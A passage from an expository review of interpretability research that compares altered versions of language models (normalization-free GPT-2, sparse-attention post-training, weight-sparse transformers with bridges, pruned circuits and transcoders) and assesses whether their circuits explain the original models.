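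Kanavalau and colleagues showed that the failure is avoidable. They phased out all of GPT-2 XL's normalization steps together, slowly shifting weight from the normalized vector to one with a fixed rescaling, and added a loss term that kept the final stream near a fixed scale. Their model has a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile. On the filtered Pile, its loss is 2.400, compared with 2.399 for the earlier altered version of GPT-2 XL, even though the earlier version fails catastrophically on a few inputs that theirs handles far better.

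### Can the new models stand in for the originals?

Baroni and colleagues write that researchers can study their models in their own right or as proxies for the originals. They advise caution with the second use because the internals are similar but not identical. Heimersheim said nobody knew whether findings would carry over to the original model, and mainly wanted a capable language model that researchers could understand completely, even if GPT-2 works differently.

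Heimersheim also took the small loss in performance as evidence that treating σ as constant probably hides nothing important. The confidence neurons are a counterexample, because direct logit attribution treats σ as constant and so misses their effect. A model that can learn to work without a component may still have relied on it before, and the unmodified GPT-2 stops working when all its divisors are made constant. Baroni and colleagues at first concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that these models can reach comparable performance without it.

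In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed normalization from a modified model of GPT-2's size so that a solver, a program that checks logical statements, could verify a circuit in it. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the baseline was the model before 5,000 further training steps, so the increase caused by removing normalization may be larger. After Somani made more changes to the model, the solver confirmed that a circuit with three connections chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 test prompts. Somani stresses that this result describes the constructed model and not the unmodified one.

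A smaller experiment by Somani shows that fine-tuning can restore a model's outputs without restoring the mechanism. Somani replaced attention heads in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with short, readable programs and fine-tuned the rest. In one run the KL divergence fell to 0.0000074, meaning the outputs matched almost perfectly, but the model had learned to bypass the programs. In the larger model, Somani therefore trained only weights that have no effect when the program is switched off, so that training could not create a new way around it.

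## Post-training a language model to use sparse attention

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) deliberately cause the kind of internal change that Somani tried to prevent. They train an existing language model to pass information between far fewer tokens while keeping its loss close to its original value, then trace circuits in the trained model.

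In an ordinary attention head, every token gives some weight to every earlier one, because softmax never returns exactly zero. Most of these links are weak, but there are so many that a researcher can't ignore them without checking. Draye and colleagues illustrate sparse attention with small transformers trained to add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model spreads its attention widely. A sparse model, trained with a penalty on links, attends to the digits it has to add in its first layer and to the carry, if there is one, in its second. Both models get the answer right, but the sparse model's attention pattern doesn't explain how the ordinary model adds.

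### A gate on every link

Draye and colleagues use the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which normally only sets a link's score, to decide whether the link is open at all:

A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, d is the length of a key vector, and the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. If A_ij is 0, no information passes along that link. A smooth approximation to the random draw lets training adjust the probabilities by gradient descent.

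The gates have to be all-or-nothing because a small weight can still carry information. *SPARTAN* (2024) makes this argument for the method's original use, predicting how objects in a scene change. It explains that a model with ordinary attention can use an object's information even when other objects get more weight, so a cutoff on the weights may keep spurious links and drop necessary ones.

The gate has no weights of its own, so training can close a link only by changing the queries and keys. Suppose d is 64 and a head can attend to three tokens:

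| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product before training | 16 | 6 | −8 |
| Chance that the link is open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax weight | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dot product after training | 16 | −6 | −8 |
| Chance that the link is open | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax weight | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

After training, the head outputs 0.90 times token 1's value, with no contribution from other tokens. The remaining weights no longer have to add up to 1. A head can also close all its links and output nothing, which ordinary attention cannot do.

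But closed links still count in the softmax. If there were 60 closed tokens like token 2, the weight on token 1 would fall from 0.90 to about 0.20. A map of the open links therefore shows where a head copies from, but not everything that determines how much it copies.

### Holding the loss in place

The expected number of open links in a layer is the sum of the gate probabilities:

E|A| = Σ σ(q_i · k_j), over all pairs i, j

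Training minimizes this number, added up over the layers l, as long as the next-token loss CE stays at or below a target τ:

minimize Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

To solve this by gradient descent, Draye and colleagues turn the constraint into a term with a multiplier λ, and alternate between updating the model's weights θ and updating λ:

max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)

When the loss is below the target, CE − τ is negative, so λ shrinks and the penalty on links gets more relative weight; when the loss is above the target, λ grows and the model recovers. The strength of the penalty therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In one run, the loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, and the penalty's relative weight fell automatically until the loss came back down.

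They also add a distillation loss, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the sparse model's. They found that it made training more stable and helped keep the model's behaviour unchanged. But no loss term compares the two models' activations or attention patterns, so training can change how the model computes its predictions as long as the predictions stay similar.

### How few links remain

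Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small and to OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They updated all of GPT-2's weights but used low-rank corrections for OLMo.

| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after training | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Tokens per sequence | 64 | 512 |

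The percentages are hard to compare because the number of possible links grows with the square of the sequence length. A head processing 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links, counting each token's link to itself. If the percentages refer to such links, a GPT-2 head keeps fewer than 5 of them, or one for every 14 tokens. An OLMo head keeps about 580 of 131,328, or slightly more than one per token. Measured by links kept per token, GPT-2's attention was reduced far more than OLMo's.

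The losses match their targets by design, and the comparison with the untouched original probably understates how much sparse attention raises GPT-2's loss. When Baroni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small a little further on the same kind of text without changing its architecture, its loss fell by 0.09. Draye and colleagues' settings imply at least 19 billion tokens of further training, more than 100 times as many as Baroni and colleagues used. A dense GPT-2 trained for that long would probably reach a loss below 3.48.

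A smaller experiment, with Llama 3.2 1B and sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, did include a dense control. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. It scored 0.919 and 0.922 on two tests of finding a fact in a long text, and the control scored 0.918 and 0.925. The sparse OLMo also scored close to the original model on a range of standard benchmarks. The sparse models are therefore good language models, at least on these tests.

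### Smaller circuits

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues start with two prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer. For example, "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" should continue with a number above 63, while the same sentence with 1301 allows much lower numbers. They use activation patching to rank components by how much patching each one reduces the preference for the right answer. They then freeze everything outside the top k components and look for the smallest k that preserves 90% of that preference.

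On a task of repeating a string of letters, the dense GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one needed 9. Most of the 9 showed the pattern expected of copying heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On the other tasks, which included the Ann-and-Tom sentences and filling in code documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

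Circuits in the sparse GPT-2 have fewer links partly because closed links can't belong to a circuit, and the dense model has about 450 times as many active links. Since the sparse model's circuits have at most 97 times fewer links, they take up a larger share of the links that remain. The drop in heads is more informative, because the penalty applies to links rather than heads and could have left a few links open in every head.

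Draye and colleagues also traced how features influence one another through attention, using a cross-layer transcoder (one whose features can write to several layers) for each version of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five links carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small" in the sparse model, while in the dense model that share was spread across more than forty heads. Across ten graphs of these links, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence between features, and the computation took minutes instead of hours.

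### Dense and sparse GPT-2 side by side

An appendix compares the mechanisms of the two versions of GPT-2. On the Ann-and-Tom sentences and the year task, 40–50% of the most important heads in one model were also among the most important in the other. How this overlap compares with chance depends on how many heads count as important. Two random sets of 60 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share 42% on average, and two random sets of 10 would share 7%.

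Individual links agree much less. For each sparse head, Draye and colleagues counted the open links and compared them with the same number of strongest links in the corresponding dense head. Across 300 sequences of ordinary text, the overlap was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse heads still somewhat resemble their dense counterparts, but at least nine out of ten of their open links are not among the dense head's strongest.

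Part of this gap probably comes from attention to the first token. In the dense GPT-2, the share of attention that goes to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse model, it drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from 0). The gates probably explain this drop. Ordinary softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token, whereas a gated head can close. If many of a dense head's strongest links go to the first token, the overlap would be low even if training had preserved all the other links. The comparison doesn't separate the loss of first-token links from changes to the others.

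Either way, the two models use different mechanisms despite having nearly the same loss. A researcher who used the sparse model to study attention sinks would find almost none in the later layers, though the original model has them throughout those layers. The change is also much larger than the one Baroni and colleagues found when they removed layer normalization from GPT-2 Medium, which left most of the sinks in place.

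Draye and colleagues say they never aimed to preserve the dense model's circuits, which they consider too spread out to interpret, and that the differences after post-training are "not a failure mode, but an expected consequence of the sparsity inductive bias". In their view, post-training reorganizes the model rather than just pruning it. This view is consistent for anyone who wants a legible model, and the overlap figures support it.

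### Is dense attention redundant?

The main text also makes a claim about the original models. It says the results suggest that much of a transformer's computation is redundant, and it describes sparsity as a way to reveal the "minimal functional backbone underlying model behaviour". Barez and colleagues read the result similarly, writing that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise". But that description of sparsity is hard to reconcile with the appendix's account of a new organization, because training can only reveal a backbone that was already there.

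"Redundant" could mean that a link does nothing in the original, or that a retrained model can manage without it. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and post-training moves the whole job to head A:

| | Original | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Head A's contribution | 2 | 4 |
| Head B's contribution | 2 | 0 |
| Logit of the right answer | 4 | 4 |
| Logit without head B | 2 | 4 |

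One head is enough, since the post-trained model uses only one. But head B did half of the computation in the original model, so it would be wrong to call it noise.

Testing whether links are idle in the original model requires cutting them without retraining. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, kept only the 64 strongest of up to 512 links for each token. In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba, perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss) rose only from 11.52 to 11.57, which is strong evidence that most of its weak links do little on ordinary text. In a much smaller, 31-million-parameter model, the same cut raised perplexity from 37.3 to 46.0, so those links mattered. This cut still leaves up to 64 links per token in each head, while the sparse OLMo has about one. The experiment therefore supports redundancy at moderate sparsity but provides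 little evidence about going from 64 links to one.

There is better evidence that models can learn to work without many of their links. In *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*, Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues (2026) gave each stored token a gate that decides whether later tokens more than 128 positions away can attend to it. They started with every gate open and trained the model and gates together on next-token loss alone, with no penalty on open gates. An 8.1-billion-parameter model kept about a third of the older stored tokens on standard benchmarks. Its average score was 0.2% below that of a control that started from the same checkpoint and continued with full attention. Some individual losses were larger. On the hardest test of picking one fact out of many similar ones in a text of 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 0.354 to 0.294. Draye and colleagues say that tasks requiring dense or long-range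 attention need more study.

### From the sparse model back to GPT-2

The 5–10% overlap counts against even the weaker claim that the surviving links are the ones the original model needed most, with training rearranging only the rest. Other work suggests why this claim need not be true. Aquino-Michaels put soft gates with random, fixed settings on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. With the model frozen, perplexity was 42.3. When 8 of the 28 layers could train, it fell to 17.4. Ordinary fine-tuning would account for some of the improvement, but much of it must come from the model adapting to gates unrelated to its original attention. In the 31-million-parameter model, trained from scratch together with its gates, learned gates gave a perplexity of 48.7 and random ones 49.8.

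Those gates had their own weights and were trained without a penalty on open links, so the result may not carry over to Draye and colleagues' method. It does show that a model can work with a pattern of links that was not important before. A useful control would be to post-train GPT-2 with the same number of randomly chosen links and see how much worse it performs. Sparse fine-tuning can also change the attention weights. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's attention became more concentrated after such training, so a sharp pattern measured afterwards may not have been sharp before.

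The sparse model is still a reasonable source of hypotheses about GPT-2. If 40–50% of its important heads are also important in the dense model, testing ten heads from a sparse circuit in the original should confirm four or five. Testing ten heads is much faster than searching all 144. Someone who skipped the tests would be wrong about the other five or six, and would also miss the dense model's heads whose functions have moved elsewhere.

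## Weight-sparse transformers and the bridges that link them to dense models

Draye and colleagues cut most of GPT-2's attention links but left its weights dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. They trained their main models from scratch, so the circuits in those models don't explain any earlier model. In a smaller experiment, they trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. If the translation is good enough, a finding about the weight-sparse model may also hold for the dense one.

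### Training with few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which are close to GPT-2 in design, on Python code. After every training update, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and reduced the share they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

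To offset the lost capacity, Gao and colleagues make the model wider while holding L0, the number of nonzero weights, constant. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream. A wide model has room to store concepts separately, and spreading one concept over many channels would use up the few available connections. They also limit activations mildly, keeping about 1 in 4 in most places in the network. They leave one part dense, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so that the few remaining weights don't have to memorize common token pairs.

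At a fixed width, zeroing more weights makes the model worse at predicting code but makes its circuits smaller. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed improves its predictions and also makes its circuits smaller.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel, therefore has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

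For each task they look for the smallest set of nodes that can do the job:

1. They give every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carries any information about the prompt. This is mean ablation.
2. They leave the weights alone and train the switches to minimize the task loss plus a small penalty for each node left on.
3. They adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which is what a model would score if it always gave the right token a probability of about 86%.

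Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in the circuit, the model did very badly on the task. The 16-fold figure compares circuits in two separately trained models, so the dense model could contain the same small circuit surrounded by clutter, or it could do the task in another way.

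### Closing a string

Python lets a programmer open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and the string has to end with the same kind. After `print("hello`, the model must therefore choose `")` rather than `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
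2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the text.

With activations simplified to 0, 1 and −1, the signals look like this:

| | `print` | Opening mark | `hello` | Copied to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, either kind of string | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
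| Value, double-quoted string | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, so the model predicts `")` |
| Value, single-quoted string | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1, so the model predicts `')` |

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account in the full model. For example, the account treats the query as a constant. Fixing it at a constant on all kinds of code raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant captures most of what the query does. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and two attention channels. The other 32 presumably matter for other behaviour, so the circuit explains how the model closes strings but not everything these components do.

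### Counting brackets, and an attack that carries over

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. According to Gao and colleagues, the model first marks each opening bracket. An attention head then spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, so its output is the average of those marks. A later head makes `]]` more likely only if that average exceeds a threshold. The diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues had to remove some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescale two nodes to compensate.

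An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets, which suggests two ways to fool the model. Suppose the threshold is 0.08:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |
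| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | `]`, wrong |

Both attacks worked on the weight-sparse model. The long-list attack worked on the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. This is good evidence for the explanation, because Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the circuit before testing for it.

Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Averaging over brackets would explain this, but other mechanisms would fail in the same way. A dense model might attend to the brackets that opened the current list, and softmax makes that attention less focused as the text gets longer. Long nested lists may also be rare in the training data. The stray-bracket attack would distinguish these possibilities better, since a model that attends to the current list's own brackets is less likely to be affected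 by a bracket in an earlier comment, but Gao and colleagues report the transfer to dense models only for long lists. A more direct test would be to find a component in the dense model whose activation shrinks as the list grows, restore it to its usual level, and see whether the error goes away.

Gao and colleagues also found that the tokens that are hard for dense models to predict are mostly hard for weight-sparse ones too. The correlation in difficulty is about as strong as it is between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so a high correlation is weak evidence of how either model works.

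### Building bridges

Bridges connect the internal steps of a dense model to those of a weight-sparse one. Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model, the original, and train a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it. Before each attention or MLP sublayer, they add a bridge. Its encoder f turns the dense model's activations into the weight-sparse model's, and its decoder g does the reverse. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but the largest entries of its output to zero.

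There is some reason to hope that such a translation exists. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses the idea that many effective connections between features in a dense model are interference, either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them might recover a sparse model whose remaining weights show the real circuits.

Training adds three losses to the weight-sparse model's usual next-token prediction loss. Let hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ be the activations of the dense and weight-sparse models before sublayer i, and let y be the dense model's next-token probabilities. Dᵢ and Sᵢ denote running the dense and weight-sparse models, respectively, from sublayer i to the end.

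L_match = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)]

L_dense→sparse = Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ)))

L_sparse→dense = Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(hᵢˢ)))

NMSE is a normalized squared error, so the first loss encourages the bridges to translate activations accurately. The other two losses come from hybrid forward passes, in which one model processes the text up to some sublayer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the pass. These losses penalize differences between the hybrid's prediction and the dense model's, wherever the switch happens.

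Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the two models. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, and each could run in either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on the 14 that switch between models exactly once.

### Why hybrid passes demand more than matching outputs

Suppose the dense model copies the type of quotation mark to the last token in its third attention layer, but the weight-sparse surrogate does this in its first. Their outputs could still match perfectly. But if the dense model runs the first two layers and the surrogate runs the rest, the quotation type never reaches the last token, because the surrogate's copying layer has been skipped. The surrogate has to predict without that information, and the KL divergence rises. To keep the divergence low, the surrogate has to be able to copy the information at the same stage as the dense model,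 or later.

Training a surrogate only on outputs doesn't push its internal computation to match the original model's, as Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment with two Llama models showed. Training with bridges encourages this match before every sublayer. Hybrid passes also test whether the receiving model can use the translated activations, which a small squared error doesn't guarantee. This is close to the step-by-step comparison that distinguished Olah's two sorting algorithms.

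Bridges compare the two models' states before and after a sublayer, but the sublayers could still get from one state to the other by different means. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show how large that difference can be in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time, then trained a dense MLP to imitate one of these layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones, so a correct account of the neurons in one MLP would be wrong for the other.

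Bridges also only have to work on average and on text like the training data. The dense model's activations may contain information that has no counterpart in the weight-sparse model, and dropping it would barely raise the loss if the dense model's predictions rarely depend on it. Training also minimizes these losses directly, as with Braun and colleagues' autoencoders, so low values alone are limited evidence.

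### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues also ran two tests that played no part in training. They picked a channel in the weight-sparse model that seemed to stand for some concept, changed it, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. At each token t, they added this vector to the dense model's activations:

s · c · (a′ₜ − aₜ) · v

Here aₜ is the channel's activation on the actual prompt, and a′ₜ is its activation on a matching prompt with the other answer. The vector v is the bridge's direction for that channel, c corrects for the difference in scale between the two models, and s, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the change.

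- *Quotation marks.* The channel showed whether a string had opened with a single or a double mark. On a double-quoted string, pushing the channel towards its single-quoted value caused a steep rise in the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark.
- *Colons.* In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it and `return True` needs a new line. The channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. On a prompt ending in `return True`, pushing the channel towards its `while True` value also made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

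Both effects appeared in the dense model itself, which Šekrst and Geld argue is the more informative place to measure them. A surrogate that shared only the dense model's outputs would not show which direction to push in. The two experiments therefore show that the weight-sparse model can identify directions that matter causally in the original.

The two experiments don't show that the dense model has the same circuit. A simple probe trained on the dense model's activations alone might also have found a direction for quotation type. The weight-sparse model adds an account of how the signal arises and which head reads it, but neither experiment tested that account. Researchers could test it by using the circuit to predict which dense attention head copies the quotation type, then blocking that head and checking whether the steering stops working.

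The weaker colon effect has at least two possible explanations. The dense model may store the start of the line in several directions, with the bridge capturing only one, or the bridge for that channel may be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues describe the result as consistent with partially editing the dense model's representation. They chose both channels by hand, so the experiments don't measure how often a randomly chosen channel would work.

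These two experiments are still the main evidence for bridges. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still calls the results on dense models preliminary. Comparing circuits extracted separately from a dense and a weight-sparse model is not an easy substitute. Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the measured overlap depends heavily on the method of comparison.

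### Does the pruned circuit describe the weight-sparse model?

Pruning creates another altered model, so anyone using a pruned circuit to explain the dense model has to argue from the circuit to the full weight-sparse model, and then from that model to the dense one. Drori (2026) tested the first step in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by training two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories. Drori mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller than a dense model's. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several experiments suggested that they were inaccurate descriptions of the full models.

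Drori pruned a model to do a nonsense task, which was to follow a phrase like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The resulting circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning never changes the weights, so choosing which nodes to switch off was enough to produce behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

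Other circuits did real tasks, but not in the way the full model did them. One head attended from the last token to the name in the full model, but attended evenly to every token in the pruned circuit. This worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names after pruning.

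Drori's last experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so two rules gave the right pronoun: match the first name, or pick the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the names had opposite genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, so they were using the second rule.

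The final normalization step causes part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, and normalization then scales up the shorter vector that remains, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. Holding the scale at its original value improved generalization in one model but worsened it in another, and it led to much larger circuits.

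Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori says in hindsight that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results therefore don't refute the circuits for strings and brackets, which Gao and colleagues also checked in the full model, but they do show that small size and a low task loss aren't enough to establish that a circuit is faithful.

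Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, and swaps any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their circuits don't fully pass it. A commenter on Drori's post suggests another test, in which an optimizer chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to raise the loss as much as possible. A circuit that works only because the ablated nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test.

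### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task or a circuit. They ask whether a short description can say when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python rule that picks out such tokens. They then score the rule by how much of the damage it accounts for:

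recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

L_full is the unmodified model's loss, L_zero is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only at the tokens the rule selects. To pass, a rule must recover at least 0.75, and the opposite rule, which selects all the other tokens, must recover at most 0.25. The rule must also cover at most half of the text, since otherwise a rule that selects every token would pass.

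The rule describing one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only on those two tokens reversed 100% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none. A neuron that detects numbers had separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
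|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The gap between weight-sparse and dense models is clear, and their order was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points. The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so the test misses weights that respond to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

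This is evidence that weight-sparse models are readable without the pruning that Drori criticized. It also limits what a bridge can do. Hardly any single weight in the dense models has such a simple role, so a readable weight in the weight-sparse model usually has no counterpart there. An explanation can carry over only at a coarser level, such as directions in activation space.

### The cost of scaling up

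Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software might narrow the gap but can't close it, because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in their current models, concepts in the more complex circuits often remain spread over several nodes.

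They therefore don't expect to build a weight-sparse counterpart of a frontier model. As one alternative, they propose training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less compute, but it would bring back the problem that Friedman and colleagues found with simplified attention. A bridge fitted to known examples of deception might translate poorly on a new kind, where a safety researcher would need it most.

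OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the inefficiency of training sparse models from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since tried a version of this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They replaced each attention and MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 Small with a product of two matrices that have few nonzero entries. After they fine-tuned those entries, the model had a loss of 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as many tokens.

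Yan and colleagues also found that the from-scratch model's circuits failed the reverse test on two of four tasks, including the Ann-and-Tom sentences. Ablating those circuits did almost no harm, or even helped. But about 32% of that model's weights were nonzero, against 0.1% in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also ranked nodes by a gradient-based score instead of training switches to choose them, and Gao and colleagues had found that such scores give much larger circuits. The failure may therefore come from the milder sparsity or the method of choosing nodes rather than from weight-sparse training itself. Starting from GPT-2's weights connects the new model more closely to the original than training from scratch does, but the fine-tuning used only next-token loss, so it could have changed the mechanism too.

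## Transcoders that replace one layer at a time

Transcoder training compares the new model with the original layer by layer, unlike Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning. Each transcoder receives the same input as one MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output.

### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder as a wide MLP with one hidden layer. For an input vector x, it computes

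z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The entries of z are the activations of the transcoder's features, and there are usually far more of them than entries in x. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training leaves the language model frozen and minimizes

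L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ₁‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the error in predicting the layer's output, and the second is the usual sparsity penalty. A sparse autoencoder can have the same architecture and penalty, but it reconstructs its own input, so its features don't describe how the layer computes its output.

That difference matters for tracing circuits. Suppose one autoencoder describes the activations before an MLP and another describes those after it. A signal from an earlier feature to a later one passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can measure the effect on one prompt by patching, but the result may not hold for another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish-surname feature that helps activate a later feature. Researchers can't learn from patching one prompt whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames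 always do.

Between two transcoders the connection is much simpler. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i and eⱼ is the encoder vector of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later feature's input, leaving aside layer normalization, whose divisor varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers can chain these connections into attribution graphs, maps of the features that lead to a particular output. Paths that run through attention heads also depend on the attention weights, which the method takes as given and doesn't explain.

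The encoder vectors can also show which tokens a feature responds to. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the tokens with the largest dot products included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether such information was enough to work out what a feature in the ninth layer detects, without reading any text that activates it. Its inputs pointed to a semicolon preceded by a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis, so they guessed that it detects semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

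They then checked whether transcoders do worse than autoencoders in other respects. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the loss no more than an equally sparse autoencoder did. When they judged features without knowing which method had produced them, 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features seemed interpretable. They had tuned the learning rate for the transcoders, so the comparison may slightly favour transcoders.

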